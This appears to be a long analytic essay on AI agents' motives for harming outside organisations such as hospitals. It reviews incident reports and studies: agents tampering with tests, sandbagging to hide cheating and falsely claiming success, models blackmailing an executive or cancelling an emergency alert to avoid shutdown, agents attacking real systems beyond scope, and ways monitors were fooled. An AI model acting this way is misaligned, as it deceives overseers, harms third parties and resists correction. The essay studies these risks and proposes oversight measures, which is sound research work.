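| METR's own capability tests | 18 |
| Anthropic's system cards (reports that a developer publishes about a model) | 21 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Anonymous reports from participating companies | 2 |

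METR believes most of the 24 published incidents happened in real use. It left out tests that researchers designed to bring out misbehaviour.

METR scored each incident for overreach and for deception, meaning what the agent did to avoid detection or hide its actions. Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. The lowest tier covers agents that stay within the bounds of the task, and the highest covers agents that resist an active human investigation or a shutdown attempt. Claude Opus 4.7 then placed each incident within its tier. Seven of the incidents came from the model's own system card, which is a reason not to read much into small differences in score.

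In 25 of the 44 incidents, the agent both overreached and acted deceptively. In five, it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. But an agent that had erased the evidence would be much less likely to appear in the list, and METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't report.

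The list also doesn't measure how often agents misbehave. METR found more than 100 cheating solutions in its own tests and included the ones it thought most interesting. Nearly half the entries come from Anthropic's system cards, but this may only mean that Anthropic publishes more detail than its competitors.

### Cheating and the need for more computing power

80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) describes several of the cases. One agent was supposed to make a program run faster but tampered with the test's timing instead. Another got hold of the answer key and then deliberately made its answer worse, reasoning that a perfect score might give it away.

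The case most like the freight company's agent involved Claude Opus 4.6. It was told to use an older model, GPT-3.5, through a particular account, but the account had run out of credit. The agent acknowledged that the task called for GPT-3.5, noted that the scorer would look only at the output, and used a free model it found online. The harm was trivial, but the motive was the one the argument about assigned tasks predicts.

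According to 80,000 Hours, a shortage of computing power is the main reason an agent in mid-2026 might start a rogue deployment. Companies usually give agents a limited amount of it and reward them for finishing tasks. 80,000 Hours overstates the finding when it says that agents might also start rogue deployments to pursue "their own independent goals, like acquiring more compute", because by its own explanation the agents want computing power to finish tasks that people gave them.

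Cheating was more common on harder tasks. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, an advocacy newsletter from Secure AI Now, reports that 16% of the successful runs on METR's hardest tasks involved cheating. According to 80,000 Hours, Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at one programming task once METR had made it hard enough. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for the previous model. These rates come from different models and tests, so they can't be read as a single trend. But they fit the earlier arithmetic, in which an agent has more to gain from breaking the rules when the permitted plan is unlikely to work.

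### What the agents could have done with a motive

METR concluded that the internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. 80,000 Hours describes "small" as something like a single running copy of a leading model. The agents couldn't have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company seriously tried to shut it down.

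The main reason was the models' poor judgement. METR's tester at Anthropic collected 16 effective and 16 ineffective strategies for getting around the company's monitoring, and the best internal models could barely tell them apart. Agents that plan badly are easier to study for motive because they leave evidence of what they were trying to do, but more skilful agents with the same motives might not leave such evidence. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months, and tentatively planned another assessment for late 2026.

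### Limits of the assessment

METR reports that any company could have left the exercise without anyone being told, until it approved the release of its information, so readers can't know whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. Companies could also remove non-public information, and METR mentioned this only where it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It says its work depends on good relationships with them.

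All of this probably makes the public report milder than the private ones. It is less likely to have changed the main finding on motive, because the joint report did not need the companies' approval and METR stands by its conclusions.

Later reviews of Anthropic's own risk assessments had different terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, but removed nothing. METR had much wider access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. It could also disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether the findings depended on the removed material.

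### Blackmail and a cancelled alarm

Artificial scenarios have produced much more dramatic behaviour. In June 2025, Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study of 16 models from several companies. In its best-known scenario, an agent reads a company's email and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the agent down. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive cancelled the shutdown.

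Most of the other models behaved similarly. Fortune (2025) reported blackmail rates for five models, all now old: 96% for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1.

Another scenario more closely resembles harming a patient. The executive is trapped in a server room with lethal heat and too little oxygen, and an automatic alert has gone out to the emergency services. The agent can cancel the alert with a function meant for drills. According to VentureBeat, most models cancelled it and let the executive die, which prevented their own replacement. PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Systems Can Misbehave if Cornered, Anthropic Says* reports that instructions such as "do not jeopardize human safety" made harmful behaviour in the study less common but didn't end it.

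Critics usually object that the researchers wrote the scenes so that only harm could save the agent. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, calls the server-room scene "particularly contrived". Summerfield and colleagues' comparison with an actor also applies, since a model given a story with an affair, a deadline and a threat may simply continue it in the most obvious way.

The criticism is correct that a blackmail rate of 96% applies only to situations where an agent faces replacement, has a hold over the person responsible and sees no acceptable way out. The rate doesn't measure how often such situations arise, so it doesn't imply that 96% of agents facing an upgrade will blackmail someone.

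But the models could always have accepted replacement, so the scenes didn't force them to do harm. The experiment shows which of two bad outcomes they chose in a fictional setting. In July 2026, OpenAI accidentally gave its agents a similar choice when it set them impossible tasks, which makes it harder to dismiss such dilemmas as researchers' inventions, although those agents don't seem to have been trying to avoid replacement.

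### How newer models behave

Anthropic has since trained Claude models not to resort to blackmail, at least in the tests. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes this work. The Jerusalem Post reports that Claude models from Haiku 4.5 onwards had perfect scores on the agentic misalignment tests. Teaching the models principles along with examples of good behaviour worked better than examples alone.

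Anthropic apparently trained blackmail out of its newer, more capable models within months. This supports the view that safety training will give agents reasons not to attack. If self-preservation came automatically with intelligence, blackmail should have been harder to train out of those models.

Training against one kind of misbehaviour doesn't necessarily remove others, and a company can hardly train against a failure that nobody has thought of or run into. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four more failures in leading models acting as agents: sabotaging code, assisting fraud, coaching whistleblowers and mislabelling.

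### Measuring propensity under pressure

Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) tried to measure propensity on a larger scale in *PropensityBench*. They built 979 scenarios and ran each under six kinds of pressure, such as a lack of time, money or other resources, for a total of 5,874 tasks.

In each scenario, an agent has a job to do and two tools for it, one safe and one harmful. The instructions forbid using the harmful tool and explain the damage it would cause. The safe tool always returns an error that the agent can't fix, and the agent receives up to twelve messages urging it more and more strongly to finish. The run ends when the agent uses the harmful tool or the messages run out. Everything is simulated, and the harmful tool requires no skill, so the test separates the agent's willingness from its ability.

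Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest for choosing harmful tools under pressure, at 79.0%, and OpenAI's o3 scored lowest. When Sehwag and colleagues gave the harmful tools harmless-sounding names, the score of OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 15.8% to 59.3%, although the warnings and descriptions stayed the same. The model seems to have been avoiding alarming words more than harmful consequences. If agents still behave like this, a hospital can't count on their restraint, because a server with patient records may have a neutral name like "node 14".

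The benchmark covers cybersecurity, biological and chemical weapons, and AI systems that spread themselves. It has no separate category for critical infrastructure, and the closest match is a group of 47 cybersecurity scenarios labelled "Impact", the security term for disrupting or destroying systems and data. Public tests in which a hospital or waterworks obstructs an agent's ordinary task are hard to find, so the evidence on motive comes almost entirely from other kinds of harm.

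METR's *Progress Report* says METR put little weight on propensity benchmarks and staged demonstrations, but doesn't explain why. One likely reason is that a benchmark score doesn't measure how often the tested situation occurs in real use. Suppose that in one real task in 100,000, an agent finds that the safe tool is broken and a harmful one works. If it chooses the harmful tool 79% of the time, it would do so in about 8 tasks per million. If the situation arises in one task in 1,000, the figure is 790 per million. Nobody knows which frequency is closer to the truth, and that uncertainty affects the estimate far more than whether the score is 79% or 60%.

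METR also had better evidence from dozens of cases in which agents misbehaved although nobody had designed the situation to provoke it. Benchmarks are probably more useful for comparing models or testing whether a new training method helps than for predicting attacks.

### When an agent suspects a test

A model may also behave differently because it thinks it is in a test. Suppose that an agent takes a share *a* of test runs for tests and the rest for real situations. The rate of harm that testers observe is then

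observed rate = a × (rate when it suspects a test) + (1 − a) × (rate when it doesn't)

As an invented example, suppose an agent recognises 90% of tests and never misbehaves in those, but does harm in 5% of the situations it takes to be real. Testers would see harm in 0.5% of runs (0.1 × 5%), a tenth of the rate they want to measure. In 100 runs, they would have about a 61% chance of seeing no harm.

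An agent's suspicion that it is being tested can also raise the observed rate of harm. If it suspects about 90% of tests, treats those as a game and does harm in 30% of them, but does harm in only 1% of the situations it believes are real, the observed rate is about 27%. Test results can therefore understate or overstate how often the agent would do harm in real situations.

This makes Claude's perfect scores on the blackmail tests hard to interpret. The newer models might have better values, or they might recognise a scenario that people have discussed widely since 2025. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that awareness of being tested may be more common than the company believes.

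### Tests that turned out to be real

In July, Anthropic disclosed incidents in which its models attacked real systems during supposed simulations. These incidents provide an unusual check on this problem. Anthropic first described them as closer to operational failures because the models seemed to think their targets were part of the exercise. It has since found a fourth incident and changed its mind about how reliable the models' statements were.

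The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed and got into a real security company's database. Throughout the incident, it wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic then reran the model from various points in the incident, changing the evidence about whether the environment was real. With stronger hints that it was, the model became more likely to admit that it might do real harm, but it stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous.

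When Anthropic also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same computer output without the surrounding context, the copies were much more likely to recognise that it came from real systems. Anthropic concludes that the model was reckless and that its reasoning was biased towards interpreting the evidence in ways that justified continuing.

If a mistaken belief had motivated the attacks, better information should have stopped them. It took overwhelming information to stop Mythos 5, so its incident looks more like overreach than it did in July. Claude Opus 4.7 realised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It downloaded user data and deleted records, which is the sort of damage that would close a clinic. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often, so a false belief about permission seems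 to explain much of its behaviour. An internal research model stopped as soon as it realised that its target was real, but it kept going in most reruns.

Anthropic found no evidence in any of the four incidents that the models had goals beyond the assigned task, coordinated with other agents or tried to evade oversight. Each run included about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so the models had plenty of time to pursue something else. The finding comes from the company that built the models, but METR has agreed to investigate the incidents independently.

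In a simulated replication, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models acted this way only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. But Mythos 5 had written the same thing while attacking real systems, so an agent's statement that it is in a simulation is poor evidence that it would behave better outside one.

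Anthropic had seen no warning of misbehaviour this severe in its testing before release. It had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

### Rates from two sets of hacking tests

Something similar happened when the UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs (21%, with a 95% range of about 11% to 35%), the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and the model was running without its usual cyber safeguards.

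In July, by contrast, Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. The institute's rate is roughly 5,000 times higher, but the models and tasks differed, and most of the 141,000 runs probably gave Claude no reason to attack an outsider. Neither figure is a general rate at which Claude attacks third parties.

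Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that in some runs at the institute, agents exceeded their instructions even though they could have completed the task as intended. Impossible tasks therefore can't explain everything that went wrong, which suggests that companies couldn't solve the problem just by removing them.

### Two readings of the summer of 2026

Ajeya Cotra, who helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in an interview titled *Ajeya Cotra* that it "might be the clearest warning shot we ever get". The cheating that METR had documented earlier in the year mostly involved single agents tampering with their own tests. By July, hundreds of agents were cooperating for days and trying to falsify the records of their runs. Cotra fears that another jump of that size could give agents a motive to maintain a hidden rogue deployment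 inside an AI company, and that they would then try to fool people instead of an automatic scorer.

Others with inside knowledge share some of this alarm. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that METR's president, Chris Painter, called the attack "just an offshoot" of the agents' much more ambitious effort to cheat undetected. "Next time, we may not be so lucky," Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research told the senators.

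The other reading is that the agents were only gaming a test. Jurgen Gravestein, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks such models are "simply trained to find the answer" and have no sense of proportion. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, objects to the word "rogue" as an unhelpful anthropomorphism. Hanania (2026), in *What if We’re Already “Solving” Alignment?*, compares the tests to crashing cars after removing the seatbelts and airbags, and thinks people understate the case for optimism.

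Hanania's comparison to car crash tests works well for opportunity, since Anthropic found that the classifiers on one of its public models would have blocked its three main incidents. It works less well for motive, because classifiers block actions without changing a model's tendency to attempt them. The tests also harmed third parties, which car crash tests don't normally do.

The two camps disagree less about motive than they seem to. Cotra also thinks the agents were trying to beat a scorer, and METR's finding about long-term power gives limited support to the second reading. *The Hugging Face Incident*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the same explanation but still presents the attack as worrying, calling it a "textbook-perfect example" of an AI pursuing task success in unintended ways. If wanting to pass a test was enough to make agents attack another company, it is odd to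 be reassured that their motive was narrow.

The claim of "nothing more" is the weak part of the second reading. The gym booking and most of METR's published incidents happened in real use, and an agent trying to finish a customer's job can overreach just as one trying to get a high score can. But Cotra's forecast also goes beyond the evidence. Agents would need an aim that outlasted the test to maintain a hidden deployment for months, and neither METR nor Anthropic has reported such an aim outside artificial scenarios.

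Both readings also depend on an investigation whose scope OpenAI limited. In Fortune (2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network says the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited a crash investigation in this way. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. This access might show whether training had rewarded the agents for this sort of collaboration, or whether they had carried a habit of cheating into a new situation.

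For a hospital, the readings differ mainly in which agents it should worry about. If agents only want to finish their tasks, the hospital is at risk from those whose work leads them to its data or computers, and the risk ends when the task does. If groups of agents come to care about staying undetected, they could also harm a hospital because its systems are a useful place to hide or because its staff have noticed something. METR and Anthropic have reported no case of an agent attacking an outside organisation to avoid detection.

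## Which observations would favour each side

The lack of reported attacks by agents trying to avoid detection could mean that no agent wants to stay hidden, or that the ones that do have succeeded. To choose between such explanations, it helps to work out what we would expect to observe if each were true.

- **The task hypothesis.** Agents overreach only to complete the task in hand, and the motive disappears with the task.
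- **The lasting-aim hypothesis.** Some agents also hold aims of their own that outlast any task, such as having more computing power.
- **The restraint hypothesis.** Training has given agents a restraint that holds when lives are at stake, even if it fails when the victim is a software company.

The task and lasting-aim hypotheses contradict each other, but the restraint hypothesis could be true along with either. The task hypothesis doesn't by itself show that hospitals face little danger, though people who hold that view often rely on it alone. The freight company's agent wants nothing beyond its task and still takes the records down. Their argument also needs the restraint hypothesis, which might be enough by itself for a hospital, since an agent that reliably recognises and spares patients will do so whatever else it wants.

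### How much silence is worth

METR's 44 incidents include many agents that broke rules to finish tasks, but METR knew of none, outside artificial scenarios, that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. Suppose that lasting aims do exist, and that each incident had a 5% chance of revealing one. The 5% is invented. The chance that all 44 incidents reveal nothing is then

0.95^44 ≈ 0.105

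Under the task hypothesis there is nothing to reveal, so the chance of silence is 1. The silence therefore favours the task hypothesis by 1 to 0.105, or about 9.5 to 1. Someone who started at even odds would end up about 91% confident in the task hypothesis, while someone who started out thinking lasting aims four times as likely would end up about 70% confident in it.

If agents hide such aims, so that each incident has only a 1% chance of revealing one, the chance that none does rises to about 0.64 and the ratio drops to about 1.6 to 1. The same two people would end up at 61% and 28%, so they would still disagree about which hypothesis is more likely.

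| Assumption about lasting aims | Chance that the incidents reveal nothing | Ratio in favour of the task hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| 5% chance per incident, all 44 independent | 10% | 9.5 to 1 |
| 1% chance per incident, all 44 independent | 64% | 1.6 to 1 |
| 5% chance, but the 44 are worth only ten independent incidents | 60% | 1.7 to 1 |
| One agent in 1,000 has such an aim, and half of those would reveal it | 98% | 1.02 to 1 |

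The weakest assumption is that the incidents are independent. Nearly half of them come from one company's system cards, and a model that hides an aim in one incident would probably hide it in the next. How rare the aim is matters even more. The lack of any sign of such an aim in these incidents is fairly good evidence against an aim that many agents share, but almost none against an aim that one agent in 1,000 has.

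The calculation also assumes that, if the task hypothesis is true, no agent will ever appear to have a lasting aim. But an agent that kept collecting servers because of an old line in a file might appear to have one, so a single odd case wouldn't refute the hypothesis. The absence of any sign of a lasting aim, however, rests on more than 44 occasions, because METR picked some of its incidents from more than 100 cheating solutions and would hardly have left out one that showed such an aim.

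Whether 5% or 1% is closer to the truth depends on how well agents can hide. In early 2026 they probably couldn't hide well. According to METR, the companies' most capable models could not reason at length without writing the reasoning down, where a monitor could read it. A METR researcher working inside Anthropic played the part of a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But METR thinks the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes.

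That protection may not last. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents in their July transcripts showed clear interest in tampering with the record of their own actions, though in the cases they saw, the aim was to fool a scorer rather than people. METR's *Updates* page lists an exercise, published in October, in which two researchers spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses.

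A reader who can't decide between 5% and 1% can weight them equally and average the two chances of silence, which gives 0.37 and a ratio of about 2.7 to 1. Averaging the ratios instead would overstate the evidence from silence, giving about 5.6 to 1, roughly twice the correct ratio.

### Observations that would separate the hypotheses

Some agent behaviours would be much better evidence than an absence of incidents, but for each one a tester would have to rule out an innocent explanation or a misleading result.

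| Observation | What it favours | Explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Agents gather resources that no assigned task needs | Lasting aims | A habit left over from training |
| Agents pursue one aim across sessions after its task has ended | Lasting aims | Old notes that nobody deleted |
| Agents stop when they see that the target is a hospital | Restraint | The agents suspect a test |
| Overreach falls as training improves | Restraint and, more weakly, the task hypothesis | Agents hide it better |
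| Overreach grows with time horizon | Failing restraint, with or without lasting aims | Longer runs contain more decisions |

A tester can check for a lasting aim by removing the task. Suppose someone finishes the freight company's calculation and leaves the hospital's servers within the agent's reach. If the task hypothesis is right, the agent will stop trying to acquire them. If it keeps collecting servers, the task can't explain why. The tester should then delete the agent's notes and repeat the test, because an aim that disappears with the notes was only an instruction stored in them.

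One handover in the July attack probably doesn't show a lasting aim, although it looks like one. On 9 July, the agent that had started the message board met a newcomer with the same impossible task and a much larger budget, and gave it its notes so that it could continue the research. The newcomer sent hundreds of assignments to other agents. When Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random, nine had at some point received work that traced back to the newcomer. The aim spread widely, but the first two agents had the same unfinished task, so the task hypothesis explains the handover well enough.

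Restraint would be easy to test. A tester could give an agent an ordinary job that taking over a server would help it finish, and vary only who owns the server. Suppose the agent takes over the server in 40 of 200 runs when it belongs to a software company, and in 2 of 200 when it holds a hospital's records. Training would then have produced imperfect restraint that depends on whether patients could be harmed. If the counts were 40 and 38, the hospital would have made almost no difference. Even 0 takeovers in 200 runs would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 1.5%.

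Because harmless-sounding names affected results in PropensityBench, the agent should sometimes have to work out that the server belongs to a hospital. The tester would also need to know how often the agent suspected a test, since an agent that spares a hospital only when it thinks the hospital is imaginary might attack a real one.

The existing evidence on restraint is mixed. One agent in the July attack declined to disrupt Hugging Face's machines on ethical grounds, but Claude Mythos 5 stopped attacking a real company only when the evidence that it was real became unambiguous. Neither case involved patients.

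The last two observations in the table can both be true. Suppose better training halves an agent's rate of overreach from 2 per 1,000 hours to 1 per 1,000 hours, while the typical run grows from one hour to ten. The chance of overreach in a run then rises from 0.2% to about 1%. A developer could truthfully report less overreach per hour while its customers saw more per run. Published rates would be more informative if developers gave them both per hour and per run, and measured them on tasks of similar difficulty, because agents cheat more when the permitted plan is likely to fail.

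The rate of visible overreach could fall because agents are behaving better or because they are learning to hide it. Telling these apart requires checking for overreach with a method that wasn't used in training. If the rate falls under a new kind of monitor as well as the old one, better behaviour is the more likely explanation.

### What the August investigation left out

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack produced the best public evidence on motive, but it did not cover the question that matters most to a hospital. Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI to investigate seven questions: which models were involved, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, how they worked together, and whether the test itself had contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question to be included.

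Three topics that METR had earlier recommended for such investigations were out of scope:

- whether the attack belonged to a broader pattern of similar incidents
- whether the agents would have been willing to do more severe harm under different circumstances
- how the behaviour arose in training and how OpenAI could address it

Asking about more severe harm is in effect asking whether the restraint hypothesis is true. Transcripts alone can hardly settle this, because they record what agents did when the victim was a software company. An investigator would have to restart an agent from the moment it learned of the attack, replace Hugging Face with a hospital, and see whether it still joined in. Anthropic has since run similar experiments on its own incidents, changing the evidence about whether the target was real.

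Wijk and colleagues could not have run this experiment on most of the July agents even if it had been in scope. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research model behind about 95% of them, and said its own researchers had no access either. Encrypting a model doesn't destroy it, so the experiment may still be possible if OpenAI allows it.

The investigation covered events only up to 13 July. According to OpenAI, agents compromised more of OpenAI's systems over the following days, but Wijk and colleagues had no transcripts from that period. Evidence of what those agents were trying to achieve would help decide between the task and lasting-aim hypotheses. The investigation also didn't examine whether agents had used the same message board to attack anyone other than Hugging Face, although The Decoder reports an OpenAI update saying that agents had compromised credentials on four other platforms.

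The investigators' failure to find a lasting aim carries less weight because it comes from a week in July and from questions that needed OpenAI's approval. None of this suggests that OpenAI steered them away from something it knew about. It invited them back twice, and for the last visit it supplied a much larger set of transcripts because they had pointed out gaps in the data.

METR's proposal for independent inquiries, published four weeks before the investigation's results, is much more ambitious. As The Decoder describes it, AI companies would log every incident in which agents clearly violated human intentions, and independent researchers would lead, or at least thoroughly review, in-depth investigations of the most serious ones.

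Such an inquiry would first establish which models took part in the misbehaviour and under what conditions, which safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed, whether they deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. It would then try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs, find out whether it had appeared suddenly, and judge whether the developer's planned remedy would work.

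To learn where the July agents' motive came from, investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. The most thorough inquiry would include ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data and measure how the model's behaviour changes. If agents trained without rewards for collaboration no longer joined attacks, for example, that would be strong evidence that the motive came from those rewards. METR accepts that a full inquiry could take weeks or months, compared with the six days Wijk and colleagues had, and suggests that narrower ones could establish basic facts sooner.

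The proposal's main weakness is that companies would have to agree to it. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that, while editing their account, they knew a harsh one might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams say that, as far as they know, everyone who examined the July attack had OpenAI's consent. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony and bring in groups such as METR. Compulsion would deal with refusals, but companies might then log fewer incidents unless the law also required them to keep logs.

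### "It cannot" and "it would not"

Developers can argue that a model is safe because it lacks the skill to do serious harm or because safeguards would stop it. They can also argue that it would not attempt such harm, because nothing in its goals favours it.

An "it cannot" argument needs evidence that the model fails even when testers ask it to do the dangerous thing and give it good tools and plenty of attempts. This evidence is fairly direct, but it may not apply to a better model. An "it would not" argument could still hold as models become more skilled, but it needs evidence about what the model would choose in situations nobody has tested, including rare ones. It also needs some assurance that the model behaves well when nobody is watching.

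Anthropic's 2026 risk reports combine arguments about motive and capability. In February, Anthropic assessed whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage an organisation that used it, in a way that made a later catastrophe more likely. On motive, it argued that models trained by its usual methods were unlikely to have dangerous goals that they pursued consistently across different situations, and that its tests had found no such goals. On capability, it argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the tests, and that it couldn't reliably carry out complex long-term plans while monitored.

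The argument that the model would not attack depends on the claim that it cannot hide its goals, because a clean test result is weak evidence about the goals of a model that can. Anthropic supports this claim partly with experiments in which researchers deliberately gave models a hidden goal. The models readily confessed until the researchers trained them intensively not to. This suggests that a bad goal doesn't automatically bring secrecy with it, though most of the models tested were weaker than Opus 4.6.

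Anthropic also argues that its training tasks are too narrow to reward seeking power. To check, it had an earlier Claude model score its training environments from 0 to 100 for this danger, and none of those the model could score got more than 18. This is a sensible way to search a large collection, but one Claude model's scores are limited evidence about what the next model learned in training.

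Anthropic accepts that a model could in principle decide it can't risk getting caught and do nothing noticeable for many months after its public release. It thinks this is very unlikely at the current level of ability, because less careful models should have made similar attempts earlier and failed. This argument is reasonable, but it works only as long as developers notice and publish those failures. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence generally clear, though more analysis would help in some places.

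Anthropic has raised its risk rating. In February it called the risk of sabotage "very low but not negligible". In April it rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview as very low but higher than for earlier models. By August it had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

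These ratings cover catastrophes such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, so a hospital closing for a day is far below the threshold. The February report attributes the misbehaviour it found, such as overeagerness, to "the simple goal of completing assigned tasks", and considers it unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe. That may be right, and it fits the task hypothesis. But if that hypothesis is true, an overeager agent is what a hospital has to fear. A risk report for hospitals would need to show that the agent gives patients more weight than its task, or that it can't reach their records.

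### Could anyone tell after a real outage?

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of "Robot Insurgency", a two-hour exercise in which RAND, a US policy research organisation, explored what officials would do if they didn't know who was behind an attack. The players acted as senior members of the US National Security Council. In the scenario, a cyberattack had struck vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, and 26 people were dead in Los Angeles. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents with no known motive had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

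Before they knew this, the players' advice depended on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they saw an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI agent was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. These responses were incompatible, because a government can hardly mobilise against a country and share its network defences with it at the same time.

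About a third of the 50 players were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts. The players asked for ways to trace an agent to its origin or owner, and to tell an accident from a deliberate attack. They also wanted a better understanding of what might motivate a rogue agent, because the one in the scenario never communicated. The exercise shows how much could depend on an agent's motive, which investigators might be unable to determine in time. It isn't evidence that such an attack is likely, since the designers chose the scenario, and its agents are far more capable than any in the public record.

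The Hugging Face case suggests that a victim may be unable to tell whether an agent attacked on its own initiative. By the time OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible, The Decoder reports, Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI and at least a week had passed since the first problematic behaviour. Hugging Face saw some 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, which could have come from a criminal group using an agent. The evidence about motive was in the agents' instructions and reasoning, which were on OpenAI's computers.

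After an outage at a hospital, what investigators could learn would depend on who held the records of the agent's behaviour. If the agent ran on a developer's service, and the developer had kept records that the agent hadn't altered, investigators could find out what task it had, whether anyone had asked for the attack, and whether it had known about the patients. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, an October post on METR's site, argues for treating the tools that record agents' behaviour as security-critical. If the agent ran an open-weight model on stolen computers, there might be no records at all. A state that had ordered the attack could then blame a rogue agent, and it might be impossible to prove otherwise.

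Hospitals and waterworks can prepare before the question is settled. The RAND players looked for what they called "no-regret" responses, which make sense whoever is attacking. These included strengthening cyberdefences for critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. The players also wanted backup systems for services such as food and health care. The manual controls that Dubber and Lazar recommend would also be a no-regret response.

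Defences at the edge of the network do less against an agent the utility itself installed, because that agent starts inside. With such an agent, the utility needs limits on what it may change, a record it can't edit, and staff who can switch it off without stopping the pumps.
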